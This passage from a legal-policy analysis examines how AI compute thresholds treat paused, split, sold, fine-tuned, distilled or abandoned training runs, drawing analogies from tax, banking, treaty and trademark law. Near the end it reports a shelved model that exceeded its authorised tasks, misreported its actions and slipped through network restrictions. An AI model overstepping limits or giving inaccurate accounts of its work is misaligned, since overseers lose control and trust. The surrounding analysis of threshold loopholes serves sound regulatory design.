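All three effects matter for a duty that depends on time. Suppose a developer had to send the regulator a report after every 90 days of a run. If the pause counted, two reports would fall due by 3 October, both while no chips were running. If the law excluded the pause, no reports would fall due by then.

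A law can also give the same gap different effects for different purposes. When a storm stops work on a wind farm, the disruption does not break the continuous programme of construction, but the four-year safe harbour period keeps running. An AI law could similarly suspend progress reports during a pause while the period for keeping records continues.

### Why the analogies do not fit a compute count

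A long gap can be a good reason to treat an activity differently under each of these laws, because none of them measures a quantity that stays intact while the activity stops. Employment law rewards a lasting relationship with an employer, which weakens the longer the employee is away. The building-site rule measures a company's presence in a country. The permit rule limits how long a company can rely on an old approval, and the tax-credit rule prevents companies from claiming an early start for work they mostly do later. But a checkpoint loses nothing in storage, so the length of the pause is no reason to remove 7×10^25 operations from the count.

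Developers with more chips could reset their counts with shorter pauses if the gap were compared with the working time, as in Lord Diplock's test, because the same training takes less time on a larger cluster. With ten times as many chips and the same utilisation, the developer in the example would finish its two segments in 6.4 days. A one-week pause between them would then be longer than the training and might break continuity, although the model and its total compute would be the same.

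Employment law also resets an employee's length of service in one case, for a reason that applies only to benefits. Under section 214 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employee who receives a redundancy payment and then gets the job back starts again from zero for later redundancy payments. Otherwise the employer might have to pay twice for the same years. Training compute is not used up in this way, even if the developer has already reported and tested the checkpoint at 7×10^25 operations.

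The incentives also differ, because employees want to show continuous employment and energy companies want to show continuous construction, while a developer near a compute threshold would benefit from a break. If a reporting law copied the list of excusable disruptions, a hardware failure would preserve continuity but a voluntary stop would break it. The developer could then stop at 7×10^25 operations, truthfully say that it chose to, and resume with a count of zero. Such a list could still work for deadlines, where developers would want more time, but not for deciding which operations to add together.

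The British presumption of continuity transfers better to AI training. The developer has the checkpoints and training logs, just as an employer has the staff records. A regulator could therefore presume that later training continued from an earlier checkpoint of a similar model unless the developer proves that the later training started from scratch. The files can show which happened, so no one would have to judge whether a pause was short, excusable or part of a plan.

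The permit rule is the closest model for notices, but 18 months is probably too long. Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year, a rate that would increase it about elevenfold in 18 months. A notice could be out of date about the developer's chips, timetable and planned safeguards long before then.

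## Preventing developers from splitting a run to stay below a threshold

A developer near a compute threshold may try to stay below it by splitting its training into separate runs. Suppose the developer in the five-month example wants to stay below 10^26 operations. Under a rule that applies to each training run, such as the 2024 federal proposal, it only has to make the segments of 7×10^25 and 4×10^25 look like two runs. It could give them different project names and budgets, or describe the second as fine-tuning of an existing model. It could also have a subsidiary train the second segment, or sell the checkpoint to another company and license the finished model back. None of this has to cost much, because training still continues from the saved checkpoint and produces the same model.

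Renaming a run does not lower the ancestry count, which adds the compute from every segment that led to a checkpoint. But the count does not determine who must report the total when two companies did the training. For that, a law needs an aggregation rule, which specifies whose activities to add together. Some laws also have an anti-avoidance rule against dividing an activity to escape a duty.

California's SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies when it identifies large developers, but its compute test refers to what a "person" has used or intends to use. If a parent company performs the first segment and its subsidiary performs the second, the result is a frontier model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations. Each company could still argue that it did not itself use enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might reject that argument, but the law does not expressly address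 it.

### Fine-tuning, reuse and expansion

A developer can also divide the work by technique. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), examines several methods that raise a model's abilities while keeping its counted compute low. Its proposals for the United States refer to the threshold of 10^26 in Executive Order 14110, which was still in force when they wrote.

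| Technique | Estimated saving in compute | Proposed repair for a 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the threshold | None needed | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing an existing model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times | Cover every model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lower the threshold to 10^25 |
| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to 5×10^25, or to 2×10^25 as a precaution |

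The 15% figure comes from scaling data, in which a model's loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that is clearly more than noise. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, which they round up to a 15% increase. They prefer this threshold to counting all fine-tuning because most fine-tuning uses very little compute and regulators could not track the more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

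In the five-month example, the second segment is 57% of the first, so it would count. But the rule leaves a smaller gap. A developer could train a model with 9×10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 1.3×10^25 and pass 10^26 without having to count the fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would add separate rounds of fine-tuning together, so the developer would gain nothing by splitting the 1.3×10^25 further. They also claim that the rule would cover models first trained with 1.5×10^25 operations, but this does not follow, because such a model would need another 8.5×10^25 to reach the threshold. This kind of exemption makes more sense for outsiders who modify a published model than for the original developer, which already has a running total.

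They consider distillation and two related reinforcement learning methods as forms of reuse. In one experiment they cite, a new system with trained teachers needed about a tenth as many steps to match a system trained from scratch. They warn that a developer could train a large teacher, never release it and sell only a smaller student. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes the same scheme with a teacher kept off the European market, though he notes that the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities.

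Either proposed repair would cover the student from the earlier distillation example, which took 2×10^25 operations to train and whose teacher took more than 10^26. But lowering the threshold tenfold is hard to justify as a general rule, because a tenfold saving is the upper end of the estimates. In another comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos present, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5, and they acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. The repair based on the teacher's compute needs no estimate of savings, but the regulator must be able to find out about teachers that the developer never released.

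The training before and after an expansion may stay below 10^26 operations separately but exceed it together, which the ancestry count already covers. Expansion may also produce a model as capable as one trained from scratch with 10^26 operations, even though the true total is only 5×10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold so that equally capable models are treated equally. But better data and better algorithms also save compute, and a law that adjusts its threshold for one technique invites disputes about whether to adjust it for the others. Regular reviews of the threshold seem a better response to improvements in efficiency.

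### A fixed window: nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Its 1990 protocol counts explosions as a single test if they occur within an area two kilometres across and within a total of 0.1 second. Two 100-kiloton explosions set off 0.05 seconds apart at the same spot would therefore count as one 200-kiloton test, which exceeds the limit, but if they were 0.2 seconds apart, they would count as two permitted tests.

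A companion agreement, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), covers explosions for purposes such as excavation and groups them by the gap between explosions instead of the total period. Explosions form a group if no more than five seconds separate each from the next and straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each can link their positions. Ten explosions at five-second intervals therefore count as one group, although the last comes 45 seconds after the first. For AI training, a limit on each gap would work better than a limit on the total period, because a run can last for months with only short stops.

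Both windows can be easy to avoid without defeating the limit's purpose, which is to keep explosions small. A country that replaces a 300-kiloton explosion with two well-separated explosions of 150 kilotons has set off smaller explosions. The 1976 treaty even allows a group of explosions to total up to 1.5 megatons if each stays within 150 kilotons and the other side can identify and measure each one. Splitting AI training doesn't make the resulting model less capable, because the second segment builds on the first as if training had never stopped.

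Another feature of the 1976 treaty would transfer better. Under its protocol, every underground nuclear explosion outside the official test sites counts as a peaceful one and is subject to the treaty's limits, so a country can't escape those limits by calling the explosion something else. An AI law could similarly count all further training of inherited parameters, whether the developer calls it fine-tuning, research or a new product.

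### A window and an offence: cash reports

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank treats several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank has to count transactions at all its domestic branches, so it must report deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 that a customer makes at two branches on a Monday, but not if the customer makes the second deposit on Tuesday.

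Because this window is easy to avoid, Congress made avoidance a separate offence, called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to divide transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years, or ten in aggravated cases. The regulatory definition, reproduced in QuickCen's *31 CFR 1010.100(xx)*, covers transactions of any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days. Splitting a deposit between Monday and Tuesday to avoid a report can therefore be an offence even though the bank has nothing to report.

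The main difficulty is proving the customer's intent. In the leading case, Waldemar Ratzlaf brought a Nevada casino $100,000 in cash towards a $160,000 debt. After casino staff told him about the reporting rules, he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each (Pomeroy-Murphy, *Ratzlaf v. United States*). The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) held that intending to avoid the reports was not enough for a conviction. The law punished only people who broke it "willfully", so prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting transactions to avoid reports, known as structuring, was illegal. In September 1994, Congress responded directly to the case by removing this requirement for structuring (U.S. Department of Justice, *2033. Structuring*). Prosecutors must still prove that the customer intended to evade a report.

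An AI law with a similar offence would have to settle the same point in its text. A large developer has lawyers and could hardly claim ignorance of the law, so the dispute would more likely be about why it stopped training. Training stops for many ordinary reasons, and a company may have stopped a run to move its chips to another model and also been glad to avoid a report.

Copying the American definition word for word would also make the offence too broad. That definition can cover a single transaction below $10,000 if the customer keeps it small to avoid a report. The AI equivalent would punish a developer that stays below the threshold by training a smaller model, which a threshold is supposed to allow. The offence should apply only to dividing the training of one model.

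Banks file the reports on cash transactions, and they have less reason than their customers to hide them. AI developers report on themselves, but companies that rent out chips could partly fill the bank's role. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers using enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). A developer could still have split a run between two operators so that neither saw all of it.

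### Connected work by related companies

Governments chose a test based on connection in the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures* (2018). Without it, a group of companies could stay under the twelve-month limit for building sites by giving each subsidiary a shorter contract. The preamble describes the wider concern as "aggressive international tax planning" that shifts profits away from where companies earn them.

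Article 14, as reproduced by Tax Management India, adds together the periods in which closely related enterprises carry out connected activities at the same site. If one company works there for eight months and its sister company then does five months of connected work, the total is thirteen months, which puts the first company over the limit. The tax authority does not have to prove why the group divided the contract.

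The article adds only periods of more than 30 days, so a sister company's three-week repair job does not count. This exempts small jobs, but a group could exploit it by using many short contracts. A compute rule could set a similar minimum for each segment, but if that minimum were 10^24 operations, the cluster in the example could train for about 14 hours at a time without any segment counting. It would be safer to apply the minimum to the combined total of the smaller segments.

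Banks use a looser test for related companies. Under 2012 guidance from FinCEN, the US agency that administers the reporting rules, a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner (*Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership*). The bank may add their transactions together if they share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank reports the combined $11,000.

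A regulator would have good reason to presume that two affiliates training from the same unpublished checkpoint are working together, because one must have given it to the other. Shared staff, chips and budgets would matter more as evidence when the companies have different owners.

### Certainty and ease of avoidance

The different techniques would work as follows in the five-month example, where the gap is 153 days:

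| Technique | Possible rule for training | Result in the example | Way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Add segments less than 180 days apart | 1.1×10^26 | Wait another four weeks |
| Connection | Add segments that the same or related companies train from one chain of checkpoints | 1.1×10^26 | Use an unrelated company, or distil the model |
| Purpose | Add segments that the developer separated to avoid a report | Depends on why it stopped | Find another reason to stop |

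A fixed window gives the most certainty, since a developer can tell from the dates whether training counts as one run. It is also the easiest rule to avoid, because a developer can wait until the window ends, and a longer window only lengthens the wait. A purpose test can cover schemes that nobody foresaw, but the developer cannot be sure how a court will judge its motives, and the regulator may learn of the model only after a long investigation.

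A connection test is usually a compromise between the two. Tax officials may have to argue about whether two contracts on a building site are connected. The question is easier to settle for AI models, because the second segment either started from the first one's parameters or did not. The test is therefore about as certain as a fixed window and much harder to avoid, at least while the training stays within one group of companies.

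Connection is therefore the best basis for deciding which operations to add together. An offence of deliberate splitting could support that rule by covering arrangements such as a sale to a friendly company that later licenses the model back. On its own, the offence would be too weak, because a developer that had not broken the law would have nothing to report. Neither rule would cover a developer that trains several smaller models from scratch and has them work together. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models working together beat GPT-4o on a test of written answers, though no single run exceeded 10^26 operations.

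### Continuation by another company

When an unrelated company continues the training, regulators have to decide how much compute it can add before it becomes responsible for the model. The European Commission uses the one-third rule mentioned earlier. If the original model took 9×10^25 operations, a company that modifies it becomes a provider only if its own training takes more than 3×10^25. The Commission tied the threshold to the original model's compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

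If the modifying company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the company becomes a provider once its own training exceeds a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an original with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. In the case above, that is a ninth of the training the company could do if it knew the original's true compute, so it has a reason to ask for that figure.

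SB 1047 would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3×10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the final version added a $10 million cost condition for the fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned with less compute would have counted as a "derivative" of the original.

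| Original model | Modification that makes another company a provider in the EU | Fine-tuning that would have created a new covered model under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10^25 | More than 3×10^25 | None, because the original was not covered |
| 1.5×10^26 | More than 5×10^25 | At least 3×10^25 |
| 5×10^26 | More than 1.7×10^26 | At least 3×10^25 |

As the first row shows, fine-tuning would have counted under SB 1047 only if the original model was already above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos identify this as a gap, and SB 53 later closed much of it by adding the compute used for later modifications to that used for the original training.

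The European rule also has a gap near 10^25 operations. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9×10^24 operations, and an unrelated company adds 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, but the second company is not a provider because its addition is only 22% of the original, and it would have to exceed a third. The first company did not do the extra training, so it is unclear whether anyone has to notify the Commission. This can happen when the original training took between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations. Below that range, any addition large enough to pass the threshold is also more than a third of the original.

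Several companies could also modify a model in turn. Starting from 9×10^25, three successive additions of 2.9×10^25, 3.9×10^25 and 5.2×10^25 would bring the total to 2.1×10^26. Each company would add less than a third of the compute already used for the model it received. The Commission's guidelines do not specify whether to add such modifications together or which model would then be the "original". But the Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of a larger change, which is equally true when a large change is made in small steps.

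Companies cannot avoid the European rule by hiring a contractor, because the Commission treats further development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model. A sale followed by a licence back to the seller could also fall under this rule if the buyer was really working for the seller.

### The sale of a half-trained checkpoint

Suppose the developer in the European version of the example genuinely sells its checkpoint of 7×10^24 operations during the pause, and the buyer adds 4×10^24. That is 57% of the original compute, so the buyer becomes a provider. It must count the compute used to train the parameters it bought, which brings the total to 1.1×10^25, and notify the Commission. If the seller planned from the start to reach that total, it has already filed a notice for a model it no longer controls.

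The seller may have duties too. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company first makes it available to another company in the EU, so a sale there would probably make the seller the provider of the unfinished model. If the sale is outside the EU and the buyer builds the model into a product for the European market, the seller is still the provider under the guidelines, unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. In that case the buyer is the provider. The guidelines do not discuss a buyer that continues the pre-training.

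In California, the sale causes the same problem as a transfer to a subsidiary. Training the buyer's model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the seller used only 7×10^25 and the buyer only 4×10^25. Adding the compute of related companies would not solve this, because the buyer and seller are unrelated.

The buyer is the better choice to report the total compute, since it decides whether training continues and how far. The seller knows how much compute the checkpoint took, so the law should require it to give the buyer that figure with the files. If the seller has already notified the regulator, it should also report the sale and name the buyer. Making the seller responsible for the finished model would be unfair unless it kept some control over the later training.

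A buyer might still claim that it never received the figure. The law could then presume that the checkpoint had already reached the threshold unless the buyer shows otherwise. This would give buyers a strong reason to insist on the records. But it would be too harsh on small companies that use openly published models, because they cannot demand records from a developer they have no contract with. They would need an exemption for modest amounts of further training, such as the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, measured against an estimate of the original model's training compute when the actual figure is missing.

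## When a training run counts as abandoned

A developer may keep the checkpoint from a paused run without selling it or resuming the run. After a few years nobody would still call the run paused, but neither the European nor the American rules define when it becomes abandoned. Other areas of law establish abandonment in three ways. A court can infer it from the owner's intention and conduct, the law can presume it after a set time unless someone proves otherwise, or the law can set an end date that applies whatever the owner intended.

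### Intention and conduct

Under the common law, an owner abandons an object by giving it up, intending to no longer own it. Disuse alone is not enough, so someone who leaves a bicycle in a shed for ten years still owns it.

Courts in England and Wales apply a related test to the use of land. An owner who stops a lawful use can normally restart it without planning permission, but loses that right by abandoning the use. In *Hartley v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the owner of a site had sold both petrol and cars. After he died, his widow sold only petrol for about four years, and the next owner started selling cars again. The Court of Appeal agreed with the minister that the family had abandoned the car sales, so the new owner needed permission.

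In a 1985 case about the Castell-y-Mynach estate in Wales, the court considered four factors:

- the physical condition of the building
- the length of time without use
- any other use in the meantime
- the owner's intentions

The Court of Appeal later held that a use is abandoned if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that it had been. The owner's intention is not decisive, so an owner who always meant to return can still lose the use.

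These factors work badly for a training run. A ruined building suggests that its owner won't return, but a checkpoint does not decay, so its condition would count against abandonment for as long as the file exists. A regulator can at least measure the length of time. Other use is ambiguous because the developer may have moved its chips to another model but left the checkpoint untouched, so it could still resume training. The regulator would have to infer the developer's intentions from budgets and internal messages, and the developer could change those intentions at any time.

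### A presumption after three years

Under US trademark law (15 U.S.C. § 1127), an owner abandons a mark when it stops using the mark "with intent not to resume such use". A court may infer that intent from the circumstances. Three consecutive years without use are prima facie evidence of abandonment, which is sufficient unless the owner rebuts it. Congress increased this period from two years in a 1994 amendment.

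A trademark owner can counter a claim of abandonment with evidence that it planned to resume use, but a vague hope of doing so is not enough. According to WTR (2024), a trademark publication, the question is whether the owner intended to resume use "in the reasonably foreseeable future". TMCA's *Trademark Abandonment* describes a case about the bourbon name Cowboy Little Barrel, whose owner lost before a jury and again on appeal because it had too little evidence of why it had stopped using the name and how it planned to start again.

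Lack of money is a common explanation for stopping. One company stopped selling chicken under the name Pollo Picú in 2011 because of financial difficulties. Another company applied to register the name in 2016, and a district court held that the first company had abandoned it. The first company appealed to the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that its finances excused the gap and that it had shown an intent to resume (First Circuit, 2024). A developer that stops training because it can no longer pay for chips could make both arguments.

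A similar presumption would help with the gap in California's law, where a company's status depends on what it intends. If a company says it "may return to the model" but has no budget, team or date, its intention would be presumed to have lapsed after the set time. A company with a chip reservation for the following spring could rebut the presumption.

Unlike a trademark owner, who resists a finding of abandonment because it would lose a right, a developer will often want one because it would be released from a duty. If a law copied the American presumption unchanged, the developer would only have to prove that time had passed.

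Trademark law's rule that whoever claims abandonment must prove it fits training better than its presumption of abandonment does. According to Schwartz in the UC Davis Law Review, some US courts require proof only that abandonment is more likely than not, while others require clear and convincing evidence. The person claiming that a trademark was abandoned is usually an outsider with little access to the owner's records. Mondaq's *TTAB denies cancellation of ORGANIC ZONE* reports on a challenger that failed because it could not prove three years without use. With a training run, the developer would normally be the one claiming abandonment, and it has the logs.

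The statute also disregards use that an owner makes "merely to reserve a right in a mark". A training rule with a time limit would need a similar exclusion, because a developer sometimes benefits from keeping a run open. One such benefit is the extra time that European law gives to models on the market before August 2025. Without this exclusion, a developer could train an old checkpoint for an hour every few months and claim that the run had never stopped.

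### A deemed end after two years

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), depends much less on proof of intention. Under Article 37(7), if a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) temporarily halts a trial and does not resume it within two years, the trial ends on the day the two years expire. If the sponsor decides earlier not to resume, the trial ends on the date of that decision.

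The provision makes no exception for a sponsor that still hopes to continue. But CCMO's *Temporary halt*, guidance from the Dutch authority for medical research, explains that a sponsor can apply within the two years for a restart date after they expire. A sponsor with a real plan to restart can therefore keep the trial open.

The sponsor must also submit a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, whatever the outcome. If a sponsor halts a trial on 1 March 2026 and does nothing more, the trial ends on 1 March 2028 and the summary is due by 1 March 2029, so the sponsor cannot put off the summary indefinitely by leaving the trial suspended. If the sponsor instead decides on 1 September 2026 not to resume, the trial ends that day and the summary is due by 1 September 2027.

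A rule for training could work the same way. When a run ended, the developer would stop filing periodic reports but would have to file a final one, covering the compute used, the reason for stopping and what happened to the checkpoint. Otherwise a regulator that learned of a planned run of 1.1×10^26 operations might never find out that training had stopped at 7×10^25.

Two years is probably too long for this purpose, just as 18 months would be for a notice. A developer with no plans for its old checkpoint would have to keep reporting no activity for the whole period.

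### How far a deeming rule reaches

Article 37(7) is a deeming rule: it treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is. Such rules are common where officials need a date or an answer and the truth is uncertain. Elsewhere, the Clinical Trials Regulation treats an application as complete if the authorities do not reply within the time allowed, even if a document is missing. It treats the application as having lapsed if the sponsor does not supply missing material in time, even if the sponsor still wants the trial.

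A deeming rule can be conclusive, meaning no evidence can overturn it, or rebuttable, meaning a party may prove the contrary. The AI Act's presumption about models above 10^25 operations is rebuttable, and the European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider. A conclusive rule is better suited to a deadline, while a rebuttable rule is better suited to a fact that one side can prove.

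It is harder to decide how much else follows from the fiction. The leading recent British authority is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2020). Martin Fowler, a diver who lived in South Africa, worked in British waters. Under the UK-South Africa tax treaty, Britain could tax him if he was an employee, but only South Africa could tax his profits if he ran his own business without a permanent base in Britain. The courts assumed for the purposes of the case that he was an employee. But a British statute treated employed seabed divers as if they were carrying on a trade, so Fowler argued that he was in business under the treaty too and owed Britain nothing.

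A majority of the Court of Appeal agreed with him, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Briggs found that Parliament had created the fiction because these divers often paid their own costs and deserved the more generous deductions available to the self-employed. The fiction changed how Britain taxed their income but didn't affect whether Britain could tax it. The statute also used "employment" and "trade" in their ordinary senses, so it did not give the words in the treaty a new meaning.

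Lord Briggs drew on guidance from earlier cases. A court should identify the purposes of the fiction and the people it is meant to affect, and apply it no further. It should avoid unjust, absurd or anomalous results unless clear words require them. But it should accept the consequences that would inevitably follow if the fiction were true. He acknowledged that these principles can conflict.

Suppose a law treats a training run as having ended if training does not resume within 12 months. A developer stops at 7×10^25 operations, waits 13 months and then performs another 4×10^25 from the same checkpoint. In a dispute, the developer could argue that a run that has ended cannot continue, so the later training is a new run with its own count. The regulator would reply that the rule exists to prevent pointless reports, and that leaving most of the model's compute out of the count would be as anomalous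 as exempting a diver from tax because of a rule about his expenses.

*Fowler* supports the regulator's position, but it does not bind courts in California or the EU, and the developer's argument has some merit. A legislature can avoid the dispute by stating that the run ends "for the purposes of periodic reporting" and that its ending does not affect the compute count.

### Declarations, idle time and deletion

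A law still has to specify what evidence of abandonment it will accept. The simplest is a declaration by the developer, which gives the regulator a clear date and can carry a penalty if it is knowingly false. But a declaration takes little effort to make and is easy to reverse. A developer could honestly declare a run abandoned in April, see a competitor's results in August and load the checkpoint in September. The declaration would have been true, because it described the company's intention in April, but the regulator could not have used it to predict whether the developer would return to the run.

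A period without training is harder to fake, at least for a large model, because thousands of chips leave usage and power records. Checking for one also doesn't require working out what anyone intended. But the gap shows only that training has not happened. A developer can still resume after a long gap, although that is less likely.

Of the three, only deleting the weights (the parameters in a saved model) prevents resumption, and the deletion must cover every copy of them. Deleting the optimiser state would not be enough, since the K2 Team discarded it and carried on training for another eight trillion tokens. A full set of parameters is also not difficult to hide. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive. Even if a developer proves that it deleted a particular file, it cannot easily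 prove that no other copy exists.

If deleting checkpoints were the only way to end a duty, developers would have a reason to destroy ones that researchers could still learn from. They might also destroy evidence. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent slipped through a gap in the company's network restrictions. Investigators of such an incident may need the checkpoint to reproduce the behaviour, so a developer should not be able to end its duties early by deleting it.

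Each kind of evidence is enough for some purposes. A declaration that a run has been abandoned, followed by several months without training, would justify ending progress reports, because a mistake is easy to correct once training restarts. Neither the declaration nor the pause in training could justify leaving a surviving checkpoint unguarded.

### Two shelved models

Shelving a model does not necessarily mean abandoning its training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI gave no new date for the model, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra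 înainte de lansare*.

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and to keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6. On that account, OpenAI gave up a release, but the parameters remain in use. Under a test based on the intended product, the run would count as abandoned. It would not under a test based on intention and conduct, because OpenAI has said it intends to keep working on the model. A two-year clock would stop as soon as training resumed. If a later GPT-6 version inherits the parameters, its ancestry count will include all the training behind GPT-6.1 Astra up to the checkpoint that OpenAI uses.

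Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a less clear case. Meta announced the model in April 2025, while it was still in training, and said it had 288 billion active parameters. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but had delayed the release because of poor internal results, and that staff had stopped running new tests. If Meta trained Behemoth on the 30 trillion tokens it reported for the Llama 4 training data, the formula C ≈ 6PD gives about 5×10^25 FLOP, which would be well above the European threshold and about half the Californian one.

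Neither the announcement nor the newspaper report establishes whether Meta gave up the model for good or what happened to the checkpoint. An outsider applying the four planning factors would know roughly how long the model had been idle and almost nothing about the other three. A deeming rule would at least give the run an end date.

### What abandonment could end

Abandoning a training run could affect the duty to report it, the duty to secure its weights, and whether its compute counts if someone trains the checkpoint further. The reasons differ for each.

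Regulators use periodic reports to learn what is coming. Once a developer has stopped training and has no plan to resume, the reports contain nothing new, and the only drawback of ending them is that the regulator may not know if the plan changes. The European Commission already has a procedure for a similar risk. If a provider persuades the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the provider's additional duties end when it learns of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. Similarly, a developer could stop reporting on an abandoned run but be required to report again if it decides to train from the checkpoint.

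Security is different because the danger comes from the checkpoint file, which a thief could use just as well after the developer abandons the run as before. Theft may be even more serious if the developer stopped because it considered the model too unsafe to release. California already requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights. In Europe, the duty to protect a systemic-risk model lasts, where appropriate, for its entire lifecycle, and the Commission's guidelines do not make abandonment the end of that lifecycle. Neither rule clearly covers the paused checkpoint in the example, which is below the threshold in both versions.

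Requiring strong protection forever would be excessive. After enough time, anyone may be able to download a better model for free, and a thief would gain little by stealing the old one. Abandonment is the wrong test for relaxing the duty, because this reason depends on what other models can do and applies equally to models that the developer finished and released. The duty should end when the developer has deleted every copy or when the checkpoint no longer adds to the risk.

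Including past compute is the most disputed of the three. A developer could reasonably argue that past compute should stop counting after a few years. The company may have lost the records, and it should be able to close a project at some point. Old compute also achieved less than the same amount would today. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, then 7×10^25 operations from three years ago achieved about as much as 4.4×10^24 would today. Counting them in full overstates what the old checkpoint contributes.

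Compute spent before a pause should still count if the developer resumes from the old checkpoint, even years later. A company that thinks the checkpoint is nearly worthless can train from scratch and start its count at zero. If it loads the old parameters instead, it presumably expects them to save a meaningful amount of work. Existing thresholds don't discount compute for age in any other case. A model that took 1.1×10^26 operations in one uninterrupted run three years ago is still above 10^26 today, and a pause in the middle is no reason to treat it more leniently. If records of the earlier training are lost, a law can allow estimates.

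How much harm a reset would do depends on what a developer must do to trigger it. If a declaration were enough, the developer in the example could declare the run abandoned on Monday, resume on Tuesday and stay below the threshold. If a reset required three years without training, few companies would wait, because the model would be far behind by then. A reset after a long period would therefore be a small loophole, but its only benefit would be simpler record-keeping, and the loophole could grow if progress slowed and old checkpoints kept their value for longer.

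Past compute should therefore count whenever someone trains the old parameters further, even if everyone involved had honestly given up on the run.

### The compute of a failed run

If the developer instead abandons the old parameters, works out what went wrong and trains a new model from scratch, the Commission's exclusion for compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans" may apply. Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data.

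A large failed run does not closely resemble either example. A developer that spends 7×10^24 operations on pre-training is trying to produce a model, and what it learns if the model disappoints is a by-product. But the exclusion depends on how the compute contributed to the new model, not on what the developer originally wanted. On the most natural reading, a failed run falls under the exclusion if the developer carries over only knowledge. The guidelines' account of a model's lifecycle supports this reading, since a new large pre-training run begins a new lifecycle.

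The word "only" does a lot of work here. Suppose the failed run took 7×10^24 operations and the new model's own training takes 6×10^24. The new model's count then depends on what the developer reuses:

| What the developer takes from the failed run | Compute counted for the new model |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of which settings and data to avoid | 6×10^24 |
| The parameters, as a starting point | 1.3×10^25 |
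| The parameters, merged into the new model | 1.3×10^25 |
| Private training data that the old checkpoint generates with 5×10^23 operations | 6.5×10^24 |
| The old checkpoint as a teacher in distillation | 6×10^24, plus any countable compute for generating its outputs |

Only the two cases with inherited parameters exceed 10^25.

The exclusion also does not reduce the failed model's own compute count. If a run uses 1.2×10^25 operations and produces a poor model, all that compute still changed the model's parameters, so the model has met the threshold. A developer that wants to release it anyway can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission asks for benchmark results as part of such a case. The procedure probably makes most sense here, because a compute threshold cannot identify large models that perform badly.

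Excluding failed runs from the count leaves out what a company learns from them. A company that can afford three failures before it succeeds will know more than one that has to succeed at the first attempt, yet their final models may have the same compute count. But the company carries this advantage over to all its later models. Adding the failed runs to one of those models would be arbitrary, and adding them to every one would count the same operations several times. A test based on a company's size or total spending captures the advantage better.

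Distillation is a more serious problem, because it can transfer abilities as well as lessons. Meta said in April 2025 that it had used Behemoth as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model that it released. Under the guidelines, Behemoth's own training does not count towards Maverick's total, regardless of whether Meta later abandoned Behemoth, paused it or kept it for internal use.

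## Reporting a pause and a restart, and proving them

A developer that keeps an old checkpoint can resume training it at any time, so a regulator that knows about the run needs a way to find out whether it is still paused. A law could leave the developer's ordinary reporting duties in place during a pause, suspend them, or reduce them to a short confirmation that nothing has changed. It could also replace them with one notice when training stops and another when it restarts.

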